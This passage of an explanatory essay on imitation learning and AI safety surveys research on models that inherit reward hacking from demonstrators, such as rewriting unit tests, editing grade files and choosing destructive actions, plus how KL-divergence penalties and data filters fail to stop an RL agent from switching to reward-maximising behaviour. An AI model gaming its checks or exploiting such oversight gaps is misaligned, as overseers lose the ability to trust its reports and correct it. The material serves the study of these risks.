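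The extra ability might not change the imitator's behavior. An imitator that could work out the code would still enter it only where the clerk would have. Better prediction makes it copy the clerk more accurately, whereas a person who became more capable would get better at pursuing their own ends. The ability would still be in the network, though, and later training might put it to another use.

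### Speed and numbers

An imitator can do far more than its demonstrators even if it is no cleverer than they are. A commenter on Krueger's post said that an imitation of a human might be extremely fast without being qualitatively superintelligent.

Suppose the clerk handles 25,000 letters a year and tampers with a record once in a million letters. That is one incident every 40 years on average, so the clerk may well retire without ever tampering. Now suppose a perfect imitator works 30 times as fast and the vendor installs a thousand copies. Together they handle 750 million letters a year and tamper about 750 times, so tampering becomes a regular problem for the firm even though every copy behaves exactly as the clerk would.

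Speed also creates unfamiliar situations. No clerk has ever answered a thousand letters in a few minutes, so nobody knows how one would behave if that much could happen between a manager's checks. People may be honest partly because they expect colleagues to notice dishonesty. If an imitator learned that expectation along with the honesty, it might stop behaving honestly when it worked too fast for colleagues to check.

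Running many copies of an imitator also weakens Cohen and Hutter's historical premise. No individual has controlled humanity, but groups have seized governments and conquered their neighbours, usually by dividing up work that no member could have done alone. A thousand copies of one clerk might do this more easily than a thousand strangers, because each could predict the others well. But an honest clerk would presumably not want to take part, and neither would accurate copies. We can't confirm this from the clerk's records, because the clerk never had a thousand identical colleagues.

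## Learning from demonstrators who game their rewards

The clerk has mostly been honest so far. Suppose instead that the firm pays a bonus to anyone who logs 160 hours in a month, and the clerk rounds up the hours near the end of a slow month. An imitator trained on the timesheets will do the same, although nobody pays it a bonus. Imitation removes the imitator's own reward, but the imitator still copies habits shaped by the demonstrator's grades, pay and praise.

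### Copying a reward-seeker and being one

An imitator of this clerk acts the same as an agent that wants the bonus until they face a situation unlike those on record.

| Change | Agent that seeks the bonus | Imitator of the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The firm abolishes the bonus without telling anyone | Stops rounding up once it learns that this no longer pays | Goes on rounding up |
| A bug pays the bonus for blank timesheets | Leaves timesheets blank once it finds the bug | Fills them in as before |
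| New software lets staff edit the bonus file | Edits the file if it expects to get away with it | Edits it about as often as it predicts the clerk would |

The blank timesheets show an advantage of imitation. If one timesheet in a thousand contains a typing error, an imitator makes that error about once in a thousand timesheets. By contrast, an agent that maximises grades may end up submitting only one kind of timesheet if a grader wrongly gives that kind full marks.

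That advantage disappears if the demonstrator is itself a maximiser. The imitator learns one action at a time, but the actions it copies may be steps in a long plan. If it is trained on records of the planner that spends three days reprogramming the manager's keyboard, it learns to do the same without ever adding up a reward.

The imitator would also copy the planner's accidental habits. If the planner happens to greet every supplier twice, so does the imitator, whereas an agent trained directly on the reward would have no reason to. But the two become more alike as imitators improve. If an imitator has learned the clerk's goal and reads an email abolishing the bonus, it will predict that the clerk stops rounding up. Transformers trained on the histories of learning agents already follow rewards in roughly this way. The danger therefore depends mostly on who the demonstrator was. Firms can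 tolerate an imitator of someone who pads timesheets, but an imitator of an agent that reprograms keyboards is nearly as worrying as the agent itself.

### A few cheats among thousands of demonstrations

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what models learn from demonstrations that contain very little cheating. In its number puzzle, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the puzzle and its answer and the file with the test that checks the answer. It earns a reward if the test passes, so it can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept any answer. The researchers could also check the arithmetic separately, and they kept that check out of training.

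The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the kept attempts, roughly 190, were cheats, which the filter could not catch because a successful cheat passes the test.

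Models fine-tuned on these attempts hardly ever cheated at first, as expected of faithful imitators. The researchers then trained them by RL with the test result as the reward. Without any demonstrations, only two of eight models had learned to cheat through RL. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the two, but when it was fine-tuned before RL, it cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always gave its most likely answer and on 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to cheat.

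RL can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. If a model cheats on 1.2% of attempts, about a third of 32-attempt batches contain at least one cheat. If it cheats once in a million attempts, only about one batch in 31,000 contains one. A little imitated cheating can therefore make a large difference to later RL training, even when a test of the imitator finds almost nothing wrong.

The share of cheats in the demonstrations also mattered. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after the original demonstrations. When Khalifa and colleagues gave it a smaller set of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, the rate reached about 80% in each case, and it did so sooner when the share of cheats was higher. The demonstrations may also have taught a particular way of cheating. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost only by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes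 done, while a smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat by RL alone changed the target. The two models differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Khalifa and colleagues contrast their accidental cheats with the deliberate ones in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues. Most of Taylor's demonstrations were cheats on harmless tasks. In one, the user asked for a haiku that would be graded partly on its number of nature words, and the response repeated "tree" and "leaf". Taylor and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on such examples also misbehaved in unrelated ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to hack by RL alone generalised little beyond seeking easy success, so copying curated examples may have contributed to the wider misbehaviour that Taylor and colleagues found.

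### Text that describes cheating

An imitator might also learn to cheat from people who only write about cheating. The earlier example of an assistant that continues a story about a rogue AI made this seem possible, but its numbers were invented. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues ran an experiment at Anthropic that was close to the comparison needed to test this, and described the results as preliminary.

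Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents. One set described a fictional Claude that seeks reward and often hacks, and the other described one that never does. Neither set contained a demonstration. The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, then gave the models requests that made hacking tempting. They also counted how often a model's private notes contained reasoning about getting reward.

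| Model and measure | Before | After the "hacking Claude" documents | After the "honest Claude" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Descriptions of an AI system changed the models' behavior in both directions, but the effect on more serious acts was small. After brief further training on how to format answers, Haiku tried to overwrite its code's grading function 0.09% of the time if it had been trained on text about a Claude that hacks, and 0.02% of the time if it had been trained on neither set of texts. More realistic later training reduced these attempts to about zero, though milder hacking remained slightly more common.

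The documents ran to 92 and 150 million tokens, far more than one topic would normally get, and one of the larger models showed no increase in hacking. These results make it unlikely that stories about AI alone would make an assistant tamper often. They also suggest that adding accounts of well-behaved AI could help a little, though the effect may not survive later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack through RL.

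### Honest answers, dishonest reasoning

A model can even learn to cheat from demonstrations that all end in honest solutions. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and her colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests by any means, and it cheated on 28% of attempts. They then kept only honest solutions from ten attempts per problem and checked them with a judge model and by hand, which left 146 examples.

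They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions, but removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before fine-tuning. When they left the instruction in, fine-tuning on the same solutions reduced cheating.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the office example, the clerk would keep writing "I could round up here" in a diary and then enter the true hours. An imitator learns to write that thought in ordinary circumstances, which makes cheating a more likely continuation.

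The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but they made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. The honest answers seem to reduce cheating while the reasoning increases it, so the result depends on how often the model already cheated. Azarbal and her colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the reasoning deleted, which would test this explanation directly. They also doubt that this mechanism explains cheating by today's leading models.

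### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025 that they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

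A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network has two parameters, p and q. Its output on number sequences is p + 2q, and its tendency to edit the grade file is q. The teacher starts as a copy of the student, and its developers raise q by 0.1, which raises its output on number sequences by 0.2. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent moves q twice as fast as p, because the output is twice as sensitive to q, and stops when p has risen by 0.04 and q by 0.08. The student has gained four-fifths of the teacher's added tendency to edit the file, though none of its training examples involved files.

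More generally, let d be the small change in parameters that turned the shared starting network into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each parameter affects the outputs used in training. A gradient step on the squared error moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this result assumes a shared starting point. In a student with different starting parameters, readiness to edit files might depend on a parameter that training on number sequences doesn't change.

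The argument gives the direction of the change, but the size could be negligible. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network's weights, and its rank limits how complex the add-on can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

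The effect also depended on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favourite animals. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the questions came with the same standard introduction as the training data, and in 12.9% when they had no introduction. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

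Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied harmful actions instead of favourite animals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to prefer deleting things over archiving them, then had it plan safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every plan that matched any of 25 deletion-related word patterns or named a deletion tool, then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

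On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, this student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of the increase came from the style of the training data, since a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a simulation that carried out the actions, the biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

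These results call for caution because the rates varied widely across three training runs (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%). Dang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so the effect might vanish with full fine-tuning, as it did for animal preferences. They could not find what carried the trait. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks may itself have been informative. The students largely obeyed when a prompt forbade deletion.

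Rewording the data may not stop a student from picking up its teacher's traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Students may also acquire a different trait related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss a transfer. If the same held for cheating, a teacher that edits grades might produce a student that pads timesheets.

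### When the demonstrator is a model

These experiments matter more as developers replace human demonstrators with models. Before RL, developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger model, which has often been through RL itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that RL training in reasoning raised the rate of reward hacking by between 32% and 170%. Student models can also resemble such teachers in other ways. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a model fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software used every kind of action that its teacher used.

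Cohen and Hutter's argument that no person has ever taken control of humanity gives no assurance about an imitator of an RL agent. For that imitator, it matters whether the agent would take control, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne give a reason to expect that a sufficiently advanced agent would. An imitator trained on the agent's finished records still gains nothing in its own training from seizing a reward. But we can infer little from this about how it will behave, because the agent's incentives have already shaped the records.

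The formal guarantee for the querying imitator changes in the same way, because it limits the imitator's behavior only relative to its demonstrator's, whether the demonstrator is a person or a program. If a person would tamper once in a million letters and a model would do so on 1.2% of them, the limit on the imitator's tampering is 12,000 times higher with the model as demonstrator.

Base models learn from model-written text too, since a growing amount of it is online. Its influence may be larger than its overall share suggests. If 3% of all documents come from models but 90% of conversations with an AI assistant do, a base model continuing such a conversation will mostly imitate models. This could be better than imitating science fiction, since most real transcripts show an assistant doing what the user asked. But it also means that the cheating in those transcripts appears in the same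 context in which people use assistants.

### Filtering the demonstrations

Developers choose the demonstrations, so they can try to remove the cheats. Khalifa and colleagues also tested this by checking the arithmetic in every o4-mini attempt, deleting all the cheats and repeating the same fine-tuning and RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried.

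This is good evidence for filtering under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable because anyone can check a sum exactly, the check is needed only once, o4-mini rarely cheated, and it was unrelated to the models that learned from it. Filtering did much worse when the researchers had told the teacher to cheat, or when the teacher had a strong bias and shared its starting parameters with the student. When Dang and colleagues had another model audit the filtered plans, it removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate of destructive choices did not fall.

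A filter would also have to be very thorough if each generation of models learned from the previous one and then underwent RL. If Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 1.2% of attempts after fine-tuning, as its demonstrator did, RL raised its odds of cheating from about 1 to 82 to 26 to 1, a factor of about 2,100. If RL had that effect in every generation and the imitators copied whatever cheats remained, cheating would decline over the generations only if the filter missed fewer than one cheat in 2,100. A test that was harder to fool would lower that factor, so a less thorough filter would be enough. Subliminal transfer would make filtering less effective, because some of the trait would pass through records that contain no cheats. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models trained on each other's outputs and found that a trait which reached the first student faded only slowly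 in later ones.

Most office work can't be checked the way a sum can. Someone who reviews the clerk's timesheets sees roughly what the manager saw, so they will miss the cheats that fooled the manager. Testing the demonstrator may be more practical than inspecting each demonstration. Dang and colleagues recommend putting both teacher and student in ambiguous situations to see what they do, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping track of which model produced which data. A teacher from a different model family may help, but not reliably. When Dang and colleagues had a Qwen model learn from the Llama teacher, the Qwen model chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials on average, against 16.2% before training, though one of the three runs ended well below the starting rate. Human demonstrators avoid the problem of shared starting parameters, but they cost more, and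 someone still has to detect any cheating in their demonstrations.

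## Does staying close to an imitator restrain later reinforcement learning?

A firm that has trained a good imitator of honest demonstrators may still want an assistant that works better than the clerk. If it trains the imitator further by RL, with the manager's grades as the reward, this brings back the incentive to take control of the grades. The usual safeguard is to penalize the assistant for moving away from the imitator, in the hope that staying close to an honest copy will keep it honest.

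### What the penalty measures

With the penalty, training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ imitator),

where β sets how heavily departures count. For a single decision, the KL divergence is the sum, over all actions a, of

new(a) × ln(new(a) ÷ imitator(a)).

Suppose the imitator edits the manager's file with probability 0.01 and the new policy does so with probability 0.5. The probabilities of all other actions shrink in proportion, from a total of 0.99 to 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99), which is 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This equals about 2.3 bits.

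Suppose editing the file earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Raising the probability of the edit from 1% to 50% then increases the expected reward by 0.49, which outweighs the KL penalty if β, the weight on that penalty, is below about 0.30. If the imitator had given the edit a probability of one in a million, raising it to 50% would produce a KL divergence of 6.2 nats instead of 1.6. If the imitator had given it a probability of 0, the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence is attractive as a safeguard because it penalizes an action more heavily the less likely the imitator was to take it.

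Under the exp(reward ÷ β) rule for the best policy, the edit's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.027 when β is 1, and to 0.60 when β is 0.2. When β is 0, the objective no longer includes the imitator, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training can then erase what the model had learned before.

### Close to the copy, far from the clerk

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell examined this safeguard in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). They first point out that a policy can be close to the imitator in KL divergence, and the imitator close to the clerk, while the policy is infinitely far from the clerk.

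Their counterexample needs only one yes-or-no decision, whether to edit the file. The clerk edits it with probability 0, and the imitator and the new policy each edit it with probability 0.01.

- KL(clerk ‖ imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the imitator looks excellent in training.
- KL(new policy ‖ imitator) is 0, so there is no penalty.
- KL(new policy ‖ clerk) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the clerk never does.

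Imitation training keeps the first of these small, and the penalty keeps the second small. A safety argument needs the third to be small too, but nothing in the procedure controls it.

An imitator that edits the file one time in a hundred might be tolerable, but adding RL raises the probability of whichever of its mistakes earn high reward. Raising the probability of this edit from 0.01 to 0.5 incurs a KL penalty of 1.61 nats relative to the imitator. A KL penalty relative to the clerk would have ruled out the increase, because the clerk never edits the file.

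### One charge for a lifetime

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It shows how small the penalty can be for switching to an entirely different way of behaving.

An event, in the theorem, is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as "a letter has arrived from Iceland". It is unprecedented if it has never happened before. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the goal U. Suppose E has just happened for the first time, and pick any target v below the highest expected value of U that an agent could achieve. Then there is a policy that expects to beat v and whose total divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, is less than

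d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) bits,

where ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant covering the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. For an agent that adds up its rewards, K(U) is tiny. The last term is harder to interpret, but one can adjust v slightly to make the product a simple number.

The proof gives every hypothesis a twin.

1. Take any program that predicts the clerk's actions.
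2. Write a second program that runs the first one until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy that beats v and follows it.
3. The twin is longer than the original by at most the sum above, which we can call Δ. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Until E happens the two make identical predictions, so no record of the clerk's work can change the ratio between them.
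5. Every program has such a twin, so when E happens the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. The imitator therefore gives any later course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximiser gives it. The logarithm of that ratio never exceeds Δ bits, however long the reward-maximiser runs.

Suppose Δ is 100 bits, and the firm allows the assistant 0.1 bit of divergence per action over 10,000 actions. This small allowance per action adds up to 1,000 bits, so the switch to reward-maximising uses a tenth of it. The same plan would use far more if divergence were measured from the clerk. If the plan took 100 acts, each of which the clerk would commit one time in a million, each act would add about 20 bits, for a total of about 2,000, twice the allowance.

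A penalty in the objective has the same weakness as a fixed allowance. If the switch raises the reward on each of 9,000 remaining actions from 0.7 to 1, the total reward rises by 2,700. The switch diverges from the imitator by 100 bits, or 69 nats, so β would have to exceed 39 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. A β of 0.30 was enough to cancel the gain from the single edit.

Without RL, the imitator would practically never act like the twins, since 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is about one in 10³⁰. In the earlier argument about treacherous programs, a hypothesis could do much harm only if its weight exceeded or nearly matched that of the truth. Here a tiny weight is enough, because RL searches for rare behaviour that gets high reward and makes it more likely. If nothing is urgent, the policy can also imitate perfectly until some simple new event, then switch with all of its permitted divergence from the imitator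 still unused.

The 2024 preprint of the paper prints the bound as the sum of program lengths divided by log 2. With base-2 logarithms, the divisor is 1 and the bound is in bits, as above. With natural logarithms, the proof gives the sum *times* ln 2, so 100 bits become 69 nats, while the printed formula gives 144. The printed bound is still true, but it is about twice as large as the one the proof gives.

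Theorem 1 shows that a dangerous policy exists within the allowance, but training might not find one. The theorem's relevance also depends on the earlier argument that a policy must take control of the reward to get nearly the maximum. If honest work could earn nearly the maximum reward, a near-optimal policy could work honestly.

### More records, or another measure

More records of the clerk's work do little to close the loophole, since a twin fits them as well as its original does. They only rule out twins waiting for events that have already happened. Once a letter has come from Iceland, for example, no twin that still agrees with the records can be waiting for the first one. K(E) therefore rises as records accumulate, but Proposition 2 of the paper shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come rises more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

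The proof treats "this is step number T" as an event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Those numbers may lie far beyond the lifetime of any real system, so the proposition alone doesn't show that a simple event will come soon. But it is easy to find one nearby. Between the millionth letter and the two-millionth comes letter number 2²⁰, which a program can recognise from the number 20 and a few instructions. Between the trillionth and the two-trillionth comes letter number 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 takes one more binary digit than writing 20, so with a million times as many records, the description of this kind of event is only about one bit longer.

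Cohen and his co-authors compare the result with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets. The real world produces more novelty than the step counter does.

They also show that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, is worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If developers limit that distance to 1%, a policy can commit an act 1% of the time even if the reference would never commit it, whereas a finite KL divergence rules such acts out. Theorem 2 shows that only actions that maximise the flawed goal gain probability under a total variation limit, even when the reference is the clerk.

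### A teacher who learned to say nothing

The researchers then looked for the effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an RL agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The agent's reference policy was also Mixtral, which predicts text well but is not explicitly Bayesian.

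They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and could not make it work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy network that could not exceed a set divergence over the whole conversation, and gradually raised this limit during training. The final limit was 20 nats for three agents and 10 nats for four. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

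The agents learned to keep silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many more fit into a conversation. As an invented example, six ordinary exchanges of 40 tokens that score 0.9 each would earn 5.4 in total, while 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens would earn 16.

Most of the divergence came in the first few responses. Mixtral at first gives an empty line from the teacher a low probability, but the probability rises after several empty lines, so continuing adds little divergence. The 20-nat agent also had room within its limit to switch from double to single spacing between lines, which left space for still more replies. The 10-nat agent used almost all of its allowed divergence moving towards silence and only partly succeeded.

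The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The margins of error were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Which it more often judged better | Which it more often judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

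When the researchers doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence budget the same, the divergence per token halved. Yet agents with a 20-nat budget were silent more often, and those with a 10-nat budget were silent about as often as before. A lower divergence per token can therefore allow a more thorough change in behavior, so the paper advises developers to consider total divergence.

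With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference would do in about one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who remarks "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral's, as the counterexample with the clerk would suggest. They did not measure the distance from those people, which would be hard to do.

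They concede that the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because both the model and the RL were too weak. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple *because* it maximises a simple goal, whereas silence is simple whatever the reward. The experiment does support the other half of the argument, that a predictive model leaves some probability on simple behaviour nobody demonstrated and that RL will find that behaviour and make it more likely. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. The experiment used one model and one opening transcript, and included no event that was new to Mixtral in the theorem's sense.

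### Rare jackpots

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the penalty can also fail without novelty or Solomonoff induction, depending on how extreme the errors in the reward can be.

Suppose a faulty grader gives one output a score of a million, and the imitator produces that output once in a billion attempts. A policy that produces it once in ten thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves exactly like the imitator, raises the average score by about 100. Its divergence from the imitator is about 0.001 nats, so the penalty is negligible, but its real work is no better than the imitator's.

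Kwa and colleagues prove that when the imitator's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the imitator. If the errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of real quality, and real quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence can make the optimal policy's real quality arbitrarily high.

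Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models of the kind used to train chatbots and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for outputs that one of these models overrated. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so unlikely under the reference model that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from that model and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the risk of rare, hugely overrated outputs in those two reward models. But Kwa and colleagues add that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and that the penalty for diverging from the reference model can't be the whole explanation for why training with flawed rewards has worked.

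The manager's grades lie between 0 and 1, so the office assistant can't get an enormous reward of this kind. Bounding the reward removes the problem that Kwa and colleagues describe but doesn't affect Theorem 1, whose goals already have values between 0 and 1.

### What developers do now

The 2025 paper describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents held close to a purely predictive model, which is no longer accurate. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from his course on training language models, cites work up to June 2026 and reports that many recipes for reasoning and tool use have dropped the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no reference policy at all. Lambert's group found with its TMax agent that a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so it chose a β of 0.

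Developers mostly judge the penalty by whether training stays stable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), for instance, training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A β that small would not stop the 100-bit switch.

RL may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without an explicit constraint. Lambert describes research finding that, among policies that do a new task equally well, RL tends to reach those with low divergence from the original model, because it learns from the model's own outputs. This tendency can't prevent a departure that earns more reward, but it might make training less likely to find one.

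In a forum thread titled *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, the questioner wondered whether staying close to a base model explains why language models seldom find the bizarre solutions that game-playing agents found in the 2010s. One reply was that the KL penalty acts mainly on sentences, so it keeps a model from writing gibberish but still allows "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in blatant reward hacking. The arithmetic of Theorem 1 supports this reply, since 100 bits spread over a long report would be invisible in any one sentence. The questioner also noted that it would be better to limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions. For example, a single edit to the grade file barely changes the assistant's actions but greatly changes the outcome.

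### Using the cautious imitator as the reference

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes to fix this by measuring divergence from the querying imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in its top set gives it. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the clerk, so a policy that stays within a divergence budget for the imitator also stays within it for the clerk. If the clerk would never edit the file, the imitator gives the edit probability 0, and no finite budget allows it. Adding the twins to the top set can't loosen this limit, because adding hypotheses can only lower a minimum.

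The earlier invoice example illustrates this drawback. The clerk telephones with probability 0.7 and pays at once with probability 0.3, and the minimums are 0.2 and 0.3. On that one letter, a policy that behaved exactly like the clerk would have a divergence of 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or 0.88 nats, from the cautious imitator. On some letters every action might have a minimum of 0, and then every policy would have an infinite divergence. The researchers therefore let the optimiser decline to choose, in which case it should ask the clerk. A policy that telephones with probability 0.2, pays with probability 0.3 and asks otherwise has a divergence of 0.

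The guarantee requires everything the querying imitator needs, including a true model of the clerk on its list and a small enough α. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, so there is no experiment. The paper suggests that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards such an approximation, but doesn't endorse using them where a catastrophe is possible.

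A budget relative to the clerk can also be too large. Suppose the clerk would edit the file once in a million letters. Over 10,000 letters, the chance of at least one edit is about 1%, and a policy that behaves like the clerk in the cases where an edit happens has a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. A budget of 10 nats would therefore let the assistant guarantee an edit. The remedy rules out what the clerk would never do, but it restrains what the clerk would do very rarely only if the lifetime budget is no more than a few nats.

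### Does reward extrapolate further than behaviour?

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. The researchers partly agree, since they expect staying close to human behaviour to limit superhuman ability. They claim only to offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

A second participant doubted that imitation gives guidance in fewer situations than reward does. They argued that where we can reasonably extrapolate from past rewards to future ones, we can probably extrapolate "normal behaviour" too, though normal behaviour may not be safe. The commenter replied that reward applies more widely, because we can sensibly reward a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if we would not have taken the same steps ourselves.

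That is true of people deciding what to reward, but it is less clear for an agent that has to infer the source of its reward from experience. The agent with the magic box had good reason to extrapolate in the way nobody wanted. A cure for malaria is worth rewarding, but the agent receives a number that somebody enters after reading a report. The objection does identify a real drawback, because an assistant limited to recognisable methods may never find the cure. The commenter also wondered what the cautious imitator would ask in such cases. If the optimiser proposes a step no clerk has ever taken, the imitator has to ask a clerk who may be unable to judge it.

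Another participant compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier. They suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the whole conversation would also have to look normal. A summary such as "The teacher said nothing for an hour" would presumably stand out. The participant had not tested the idea, and thought a penalty measured from the real people would already work at every scale.

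### Making the agent afraid of novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, dropped the KL penalty and let the agent maximise reward at almost all times. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could therefore gain it only a little but lose it a lot. Suppose honest work brings 0.9 per step, and a new scheme would bring 1 per step with probability 99% and −L with probability 1%. The agent refuses the scheme if L is above 9.

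If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that its optimising part is never the first to bring about an event with a short description.

For any simple new event, some twin hypotheses match all experience so far but predict a reward of −L once the event happens. They give this agent a reason to avoid such events, whereas the KL penalty stopped restraining the agent when one occurred.

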